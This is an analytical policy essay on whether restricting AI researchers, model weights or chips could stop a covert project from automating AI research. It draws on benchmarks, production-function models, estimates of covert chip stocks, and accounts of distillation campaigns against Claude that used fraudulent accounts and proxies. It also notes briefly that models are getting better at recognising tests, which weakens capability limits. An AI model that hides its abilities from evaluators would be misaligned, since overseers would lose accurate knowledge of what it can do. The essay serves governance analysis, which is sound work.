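Reproducing earlier research is easier than extending it. In CORE-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis and check whether the results match. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. An outsider who obtained a company's code could therefore probably get a model to run and check much of it. Working from a paper without the code is harder, and an algorithmic secret may not be described in any paper.

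Together these experiments suggest that agents are most capable when a problem has a clear score and a quick way to measure it. That isn't very reassuring for a regime meant to stop covert research, because much of the work on training methods has such a score. A researcher can measure how well a small model performs for a given amount of computing. Chan and colleagues cite the field's many clear measures of success as one reason it may be automated before most other work. But small-scale gains often vanish in large runs, so an agent could collect dozens of apparent improvements without its owner being able to tell which ones justify an expensive large-scale test.

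### A newcomer with the same model

All the company figures describe models used by professional AI developers. Toner and colleagues say these developers have two advantages. They know the strengths and weaknesses of their own systems and can set tasks accordingly. Their companies also develop and adapt the models with AI research in mind, since it is the use their teams know best. One successful researcher at the workshop said that models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but he was describing tasks that he had chosen well.

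A newcomer would probably choose worse tasks, miss more of the agent's mistakes and have less idea how to correct them. The mistakes may matter most. Suppose an agent completes a stage of a project correctly with probability s, and its supervisor notices a failure with probability d and then has the agent try again. If the attempts are independent and the supervisor never rejects good work, the chance that the version they finally accept is correct is

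s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)]

In this example, s is 35 percent, OpenAI's unaided success rate for tasks of four to eight hours, and the other inputs are hypothetical. An expert who notices 90 percent of failures and retries them ends up with a correct result 84 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a newcomer who notices 30 percent. Over a project of five such stages, the expert gets every stage right 43 percent of the time and the newcomer less than 2 percent.

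If the agent's own success rate rises to 90 percent and the supervisors stay the same, the expert completes the project correctly 95 percent of the time. The newcomer, who almost always failed before, now succeeds 69 percent of the time without having learned anything. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent may repeat the same mistake, and broken experiments are often easy to spot. But the calculation shows why figures from expert teams can be a poor guide to what newcomers can do today, and why the difference could shrink quickly.

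There is some evidence that models already help people get up to speed. New data scientists on one Anthropic team gave Claude Code, the company's coding agent, their entire codebase, and it explained how the parts depended on one another. This replaced some of the old reference tools and let them become productive quickly. But they had joined a frontier company, and the codebase contained years of other people's decisions. An outsider without stolen code would have to ask the model to build much of it from public material.

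The outsider may not get the same model either. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. The otherwise identical Claude Mythos 5 lacks this restriction. Someone using the public version could therefore do worse than equally skilled Anthropic staff.

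To find out how much expertise still adds, researchers would have to vary it while holding the model and chips constant. They could recruit experienced frontier researchers and capable software engineers who have never trained a frontier model, and randomly give half of each group access to a research-capable model. Every team would have the same chips, public papers and deadline of a few months, but no company code. The task could be to reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. Judges who didn't know which team had produced each method would then test it in a larger training run than the team's chips allowed.

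Let E0 be the average result of experts without the model, EM that of experts with it, and NM that of newcomers with it. If NM equals E0, the model brings newcomers up to the level of experts working without it. But a covert project that recruited experts would give them the model too, so controls that keep experts away lower its average result by EM − NM. This difference could stay large even after newcomers with the model had overtaken experts without it. Controls on researchers withhold no useful skill only if the difference is close to zero.

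The experiment would need many teams because research results vary so much. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16(σ/δ)² teams per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ between groups, where σ is the standard deviation of results across teams. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take 64 teams per group, or 256 across the four groups. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons of humans and AI as one way to track automation, but warn that these comparisons take significantly more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys.

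A cheaper version could ask teams to rediscover a method that a company has found but not published. Because the company would already know the method, it could score partial progress, and the trial might need fewer teams. This would also be safer than rewarding teams for publicly discovering new ways to train powerful models. A poor result would count against the substitution premise only for the models tested, so organisers would have to repeat the trial as better models appeared.

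### When could the experts become unnecessary?

Several people close to the work expect the human share of research to shrink very fast. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used to expect AI systems that build their own successors by the end of 2028 and now thinks 2027 is more likely, according to Vlădescu. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. They give no date for full automation, but think people should take seriously the possibility that it comes within a few years.

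Their extrapolation uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes about half the time. The time horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which had a limited release in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from 16. Those would take 15 months at the recent rate and 35 at the older one, so models would reach three-month tasks between the middle of 2027 and early 2029.

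The projected date depends on more than the doubling time. METR said that 16 hours was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so the extrapolation begins where its measurements are weakest. A model that completes a three-month project half the time also needs someone to identify its failures. Chan and colleagues explain that recent gains in mathematics and coding relied on fast feedback that developers could verify. A research programme that takes months and ends in a disputed judgement provides much less of that feedback.

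Another argument against early full automation is that progress has been uneven, and some experts would still be needed if even one essential step could not yet be automated. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow research. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic sees the remaining gap as "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth solving. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

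Most specialists at the 2025 workshop expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how research works. Both would expect success rates on engineering tasks to rise for now, so such a rise does little to show which is right. It would be better evidence if agents, with no expert filtering their suggestions, chose research questions that led to improvements in large models.

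OpenAI's results so far are stronger evidence that AI research still needs people than that it will need them for long. The models' success rate without human help on four- to eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. An OpenAI researcher who works on the first stage of training said he was better than the models at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

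## Could a capable model and enough chips replace a research team?

Suppose models do overtake that researcher, and an outsider gets a copy of one that can do all the work of AI research. The outsider would then need chips for two jobs. The first is inference, which means running the model so that it can propose ideas, write code and interpret results. The second is running experiments to test those ideas, often by training small models in different ways and comparing them. The computing power used for experiments is called experiment compute. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so a project could have plenty of artificial researchers and still lack the chips to test most of what they propose.

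### How many researchers can a cluster run?

The estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers comes from a simple division. Chan and colleagues put the output of OpenAI's inference chips at about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day:

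10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That makes 20 million researchers. A day's research might take ten times as many tokens as assumed, or a tenth as many, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

They adapted the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which also estimates how many chips produce the tokens. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference, a little under half of its total. On these figures one H100 supports about 42 researchers, and smaller clusters support proportionally fewer:

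| Chips used for inference | Day's work = 5 million tokens | 500,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 4,200 researchers | 42,000 | 420,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | 420,000 researchers | 4.2 million | 42 million |

Epoch AI's own median estimate for OpenAI was lower, at 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI averaged over two ways of measuring a day's work in tokens. The first uses human thinking speed and gives about 240,000 tokens. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that would take a person a day, which ranged from 800,000 to 8 million. Scaled down in the same way, the median gives 15,000 workers on 1,000 chips and 1.5 million on 100,000.

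All these numbers assume that an expert-level model would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If it needed ten times as much, 1,000 chips would support 4,200 researchers instead of 42,000. A small cluster may also use its chips less efficiently than a company that serves millions of customers at once, and a very small one may not have enough memory to hold the model.

Thousands of copies of one model are also less useful than the same number of different people, because the copies are likely to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of virtual researchers and recombining the results may limit progress. This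 problem should be milder for a small project, which has fewer virtual researchers to coordinate.

A much more pessimistic estimate assumes that running one automated researcher takes as much computing as a human brain is thought to do, about 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI's inference chips could then support only about 100,000 workers, and 1,000 H100s could support about 200, which is still as many as the contributors DeepSeek named for DeepSeek-V3.

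How much would human experts add to such a workforce? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the total research labour of a company whose AI can fully replace human researchers as

L = H + A·K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute used for inference, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute needed to run one artificial researcher. If 1,000 chips support 42,000 artificial researchers, recruiting 50 human experts would raise L by about 0.1 percent. Under the brain-based estimate, the same 50 experts would raise it by a quarter. An outsider with the weights of a model this good and even a modest cluster is therefore unlikely to run short of thinking time.

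### What does it take to test an idea?

Experiments are harder to get at low cost. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed less hardware than eight H100s, and the transformer was among the least demanding. Its inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight much older chips, using about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. A single H100 running at a third of its top speed could repeat the work in about a day and a half. ZeRO, a technique for spreading the training of a large model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations, but its developers needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s to test it.

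Barnett's figures allow a rough estimate of what a cluster of 1,000 H100s could do if it ran only experiments, again at a third of the chips' top speed. Half of the innovations took fewer than about 10^21 operations, and the cluster could perform almost 30 sets of experiments of that size in a day. But the operations used for the more demanding innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for 2028 will be 10^24 operations, and one set of experiments would occupy the whole cluster for about 35 days. The project could then complete about ten sets a year, and if only one idea in ten worked, it would make about one advance a year.

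A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete about a thousand such sets a year. A small project's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether useful experiments still look like those of the past decade or like those on Barnett's trend for 2028. He measured how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones early and look for methods that suit small models.

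Small tests can mislead, however. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing text, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the ratio was about 77. The transformer, the most important innovation in the field, thus became more valuable as models grew. But it already had a clear advantage in small tests, so a laboratory with few chips could have found it while underestimating its value.

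Another case is more worrying for a small project. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published advice on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. They recommended too little data, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues published a correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, two years later. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and differ only at larger ones. More thought about the small experiments might have caught some of the mistakes in the analysis, but experts missed them, and larger experiments helped settle the matter.

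The mistake was not ruinous, because correcting it yields less than a tenfold gain across much of the range of compute in use today. An outsider can also now read the answer in a published paper. The difficulty arises with new methods that nobody has tested at scale or whose results a company keeps secret.

Most other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as newer ways of representing word order, gave about the same benefit at every size. Together they made training less than ten times more efficient. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the improvement the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, training became less than 100 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times for language models in general.

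This weakens the case that compute requirements will keep falling threefold a year, because that estimate comes from a period when companies were also training ever larger models. If much of the gain came from using methods at larger scale, requirements will fall more slowly for a project that cannot expand. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the largest transformers in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the results for larger models are extrapolated.

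### Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

An outsider with many artificial researchers and few chips for experiments would want to replace one with the other. Economists describe how far this is possible with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common version, applied to AI research, is

R = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

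Let K = L = 1 for a frontier company today, so R = 1, and suppose it gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips for experiments. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(KL), which gives 10. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)^2, or about 30.

A covert project is in a different position, because it starts with far fewer chips than the company. The table compares the company with projects that have a hundredth of its experiment compute:

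| σ | Company with 100 times the labour | Project with 1% of the experiment compute, same labour | Project with 1% of the experiment compute, 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.30 | 25 |

At σ = 0.5, the extra researchers barely help the project. At σ = 1, they bring it level with the company as it is today, and at σ = 2, they take it far ahead. Whether a stolen model can make up for a shortage of chips therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured well.

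Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI companies. They reasoned that if compute and labour are easy to substitute, a company will use much more compute per researcher when researchers become expensive relative to chips. They collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to chip prices. The slope is their estimate of σ. It was 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute.

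They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. As training runs grow, each of these experiments takes more chips, so a fixed amount of research compute allows fewer of them. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

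Prices explain much of the difference. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies paid for these experiments anyway, which is consistent with experiments being essential.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The first estimate isn't robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements,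 when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

Tom Davidson had already argued against a severe compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025). He used the same production function to work out how much faster a company's progress could get with unlimited labour. When ρ is below zero, the maximum speed-up is 2^(−1/ρ). If σ is about 0.7, as in one estimate for American manufacturing, even an infinite number of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI progress only about sixfold.

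Davidson thinks a ceiling this low is implausible. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every part of the software. They could also run the same test at a smaller scale, which has no close equivalent in a factory. He adds that manufacturing studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. Those studies also count additional workers but ignore the possibility that workers become cleverer or think faster. His informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1 and a ceiling of about thirtyfold or higher.

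He also anticipates the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. He says that over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. Gundlach and colleagues' results, published later that year, make this argument less convincing. If some of the measured progress came from using the same methods at larger scale, measured progress could have continued even while researchers discovered new methods more slowly.

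Even if Davidson is right about σ, his conclusion is less encouraging for an outsider than for a company. At the lower end of his range, σ = 0.83, a company that keeps its chips and gets 100 times the labour progresses six times as fast. A covert project with the same increased labour but a hundredth of the experiment compute reaches 15 percent of the company's original pace.

A small project could also choose to train only small models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of near-frontier experiments depends on research compute divided by training compute. A project training small models needs only small experiments, so by this measure it may be no worse off than a company with a thousand times as many chips. It could then make steady progress on small models, but to match a model trained with 100 times as much compute, it would still need methods that are 100 times more efficient.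 At the historical rate of threefold a year, finding them would take a little over four years, or longer if Gundlach and colleagues are right about progress at small scale.

An outsider with the weights of a strong model can avoid much of this by training that model further instead of training a new one. Developers call this post-training. Barnett noted in 2025 that it usually took much less compute than the first stage of training, though companies were spending more and more on it. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training as a way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. Barnett's catalogue covers only the first stage, so it is little help in estimating how many chips post-training would need.

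The public evidence doesn't settle how severe the bottleneck is, as Scher also concluded in June 2026. But a thousand chips would have been enough to repeat much of the field's published research, so a regime cannot assume that a project with that many chips would find nothing.

### Could a small project compound its gains?

A project that starts slowly could still be dangerous if each improvement in its software makes the next one easier to find. The possibility depends on the returns to research effort, r. Chan and colleagues use a model in which software quality, A, grows according to

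dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

E is research labour, λ describes how much additional labour speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software makes the artificial workforce larger or more capable. If E grows in proportion to the level of software, A, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r = λ/β is above 1, this growth rate rises over time without any additional chips. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the growing workforce can compensate, and progress slows.

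Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals were wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of them include values below 1. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. A recent estimate puts the doubling time for training efficiency at 4.5 months. If the first doubling of software quality takes that long, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times faster than at the start.

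The 4.5-month figure applies to the frontier, where companies have large amounts of experiment compute. In this model, a project that began at a tenth of the frontier's pace would need ten times as long for every step. It would take about 14 years to speed up tenfold, and would then be improving only as fast as the frontier was at the start. Compounding doesn't by itself let a small project catch up with a larger one that is also compounding. A small project's compounding is more dangerous under a halt, when the sanctioned developers are not advancing.

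The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for compute cut the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. They used a production function with σ = 1 and gave compute a weight of about two-thirds. Research labour then has an exponent of one-third, so r has to exceed 3 for gains to accelerate, and none of their central estimates is that high. With the same average λ and β as before, each doubling would take about 46 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings would take more than 23 years instead of 17 months.

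Against this, Davidson points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a project with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as its software improves. Both inputs then grow, and r above 1 could be enough again. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't help if every experiment has to stay close in size to the largest training run, because a more efficient algorithm makes both more efficient and leaves the ratio between them the same. The disagreement is again about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

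The historical estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may attribute to researchers some progress that was possible only because of more chips. In that case, r would be lower for a project with a fixed cluster. But most of the estimates leave out post-training and better software tools for using models, which a project with copied weights would rely on heavily, so they may instead be too low for such a project.

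A large artificial workforce also cannot remove every delay. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, and that some steps in a project must finish before others can start. Adding more workers does not help with an essential task that the model cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates gains in efficiency, which increase how much research each chip supports, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper leaves experiment compute out of its model, so it does not estimate whether a shortage of chips would stop the project first.

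### How many chips could a covert project have?

The examples so far took the number of chips as given. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated this number for a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development. It assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and did so competently, and that the United States enforced its own policies competently. On these assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

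The group's median estimate was about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, without accounting for the chance of detection. The scenario branch with a covert project assumes a smaller one, with about 500,000. *Introducing Plan A*, a post about the proposal, reports the group's estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is close to the top of the interval for a Chinese project.

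These percentages are small, but the scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in use for AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 would have 0.5 percent as many chips as everyone else's research, but slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. The median of 1.5 million is greater than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's entire stock at that time, 1.1 million.

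Suppose the project with 500,000 chips used half of them for inference and half for experiments. By the token estimate, it could run about 10 million artificial researchers. It could complete about 2,600 sets of experiments a year at the median size that Barnett's trend predicts for 2028. It might fall far behind a sanctioned programme with 200 times its compute, but it could easily do serious research.

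The group says it is still very uncertain about these estimates, which involve a lot of guesswork. They depend on how many chips companies will have made by the time of an agreement, how early a government starts to prepare and how well its opponents watch it. The estimates are also for a powerful state, and a private group or a few academics would have far fewer chips, perhaps only a handful. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so a regime would probably have to tolerate some unmonitored research at that scale.

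### People, weights or chips?

The scarce input for an outsider depends on what the model can do and what the outsider already has:

| Outsider's situation | Scarcest input |
|---|---|
| The model cannot do some essential research task | People who can do that task |
| The model can do all the research and the outsider has many chips but no copy | Weights |
| The outsider has a copy and between a few chips and about a thousand | Experiment compute |
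| The outsider has a copy and hundreds of thousands of chips | None of the three |

The situation in late 2026 is closest to the first case, because AI agents are still poor at judging results and choosing questions. Even a state with a million hidden chips would need some experts, though a small team could direct a very large workforce of AI agents.

In the second case, outsiders who can't get the weights can turn to skilled researchers instead. Protecting the weights therefore makes those researchers more valuable to them, so controls on weights and controls on researchers work best together.

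Controls on researchers may still matter in the third case, though they might seem most pointless there because even 1,000 chips may supply more thinking than any laboratory's staff. An experienced researcher also remembers how a company's large experiments turned out. In the production function, this memory adds to K, the scarce input, because it spares an outsider from repeating those experiments, while another copy of the model adds only to L.

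In a short conversation, someone who can describe the results of a set of experiments that took 10^24 operations could save a project with 1,000 H100s about five weeks of work by its whole cluster. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips could repeat the experiments in a few hours, so it would have much less reason to look for such a person.

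## Can capable models be controlled better than people?

Controls on researchers keep much of their value as long as outsiders cannot obtain the abilities of a research-capable model. But the developer may publish the weights, a thief may copy them, or a rival may distil the model by training its own on the outputs. Someone can also rent access and use the model for AI research without holding a copy.

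### Published and stolen weights

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. The time horizon of frontier models, or the length of the tasks they can complete, has been doubling about every three months. If the same lag applies to long tasks, open models can complete tasks about 40 percent as long as frontier models can (1/2^(4/3)). If that lag persists, open models would be able to do most AI research only a few months after closed ones.

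The estimate of the lag could be too high or too low for this purpose. It measures general ability, and open models may be further behind on research. It also comes from a period when outsiders could pay to question the leading models and train on the answers. If companies cut off that access, the lag would probably grow. If the leading companies stopped development and others carried on, open models would catch up.

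A government can forbid future releases of model weights, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. American export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so an export control on weights has to be in place before they are released.

A thief gets an exact copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. One successful theft from any holder is enough. If n companies each have an independent chance h of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that none of them has done so after t years is

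(1 − h)^(nt)

If five companies each had a 5 percent risk of theft a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of keeping every copy safe for four years would be 36 percent. For a single project with the same security it would be 81 percent, though a single project might attract more spies. Scher doubts that any company could keep out a well-resourced state, so the real risk may be much higher than 5 percent.

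The leading developers have said how they would respond to a model with strong research ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) requires stronger security for a model that reaches its "High" threshold, which means helping each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. At the "Critical" threshold, which covers fully automated AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) recommends tighter security for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and a still higher level for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

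In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As of early October 2026, none of the three companies appears to have declared that its models have reached a threshold for research ability. But each company judges its own models, and a declaration would commit it to expensive security or a halt, so the lack of declarations is only weak evidence that the models are still below the threshold.

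### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation doesn't require a leak or a break-in. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was over distilling a competitor's model, in bulk and under false names.

In February, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and others of "obfuscated" distillation, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only a little over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

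Anthropic then accused people affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. By September it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
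|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' services. MiniMax set up a shell company that sold access to American models but not Chinese ones. Anthropic infers that the shell company's purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with the models.

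Some of these campaigns are much easier to spot than others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, far more than most people would send. Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, so real people had written the questions. Over one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

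American security agencies have since made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". It calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It advises American developers to look for suspicious accounts and share what they find with one another, and suggests subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

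All these accusations come from the Chinese companies' competitors or from a rival government. The counts measure how much the companies collected, which is weak evidence of how much it helped them. Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. For example, it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Still, the campaigns were expensive to run and hard to conceal, and the companies probably wouldn't have continued them for months if the results were useless.

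The key question for a regime is whether distillation transfers the ability to do research. The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and long tasks using tools, which are much of what an AI research agent needs. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when few of the exchanges were about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

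A distilled model probably lacks some of the original's abilities, because it learns only from the answers its developer thought to ask for. The developer also still needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it. But several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model with abilities distilled from a closed American one. If distillation is what keeps open models within four months of the frontier, stopping it would lengthen the lag considerably, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation contributes.

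### Renting a researcher

Some of the same companies used Claude directly for AI research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to develop infrastructure for building models, create environments in which models practise tasks, and work on model architecture. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu used it to grade model outputs and to score and filter training data.

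These companies' use of Claude means that an outsider can benefit from a research-capable model without stealing or imitating it. It does not show what a newcomer could do with the model, because the companies employ many experienced researchers. Rented access is still easier to control than a copy, because the company that runs the model sees the requests and can refuse them.

Anthropic's defences have had some success. Anthropic blocks requests it recognises as part of a distillation campaign, requires identity checks from suspicious accounts, and has Claude summarise its internal reasoning so that customers don't see it in full. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking ability and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Protecting one company's model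 may therefore do little to stop the ability from spreading if a competitor offers a similar model with less protection.

Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Fable 5 was available to the public, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi K3. Withholding a model from most customers seems to be by far the most reliable defence against distillation, but the developer gives up most of the revenue.

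The American government forced this choice on Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department told the company that day that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or provide them to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

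Commerce later let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It then dropped the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The head of the export-control bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

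A single letter made two of the world's most capable models unavailable worldwide. No government could do that to an open-weight model, or restrict tens of thousands of researchers so quickly. But the order also had to specify who could use the models, and at first it treated Anthropic's foreign staff as outsiders. Controlling a model involves controlling people from the start, because someone has to operate it.

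### Controls built into training and chips

Scher lists measures for halting AI development, including several aimed at models, the earliest of which would apply during training. In his example, no more than 5 percent of a model's training data could be code, and the finished model would have to score below a set limit on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors would check the data and then test the model, probably after training it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

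The limit on code is weak because it restricts code's share of the training data, not the amount. In a training run on 20 trillion tokens, 5 percent is still a trillion tokens of code. Methods for proving what data a developer used also need more work. The ceiling on test scores is even less reliable, because nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A low score may mean the testers failed to bring out an ability, and models are getting better at recognising tests. Both limits would also come too late for capable models that companies have already trained.

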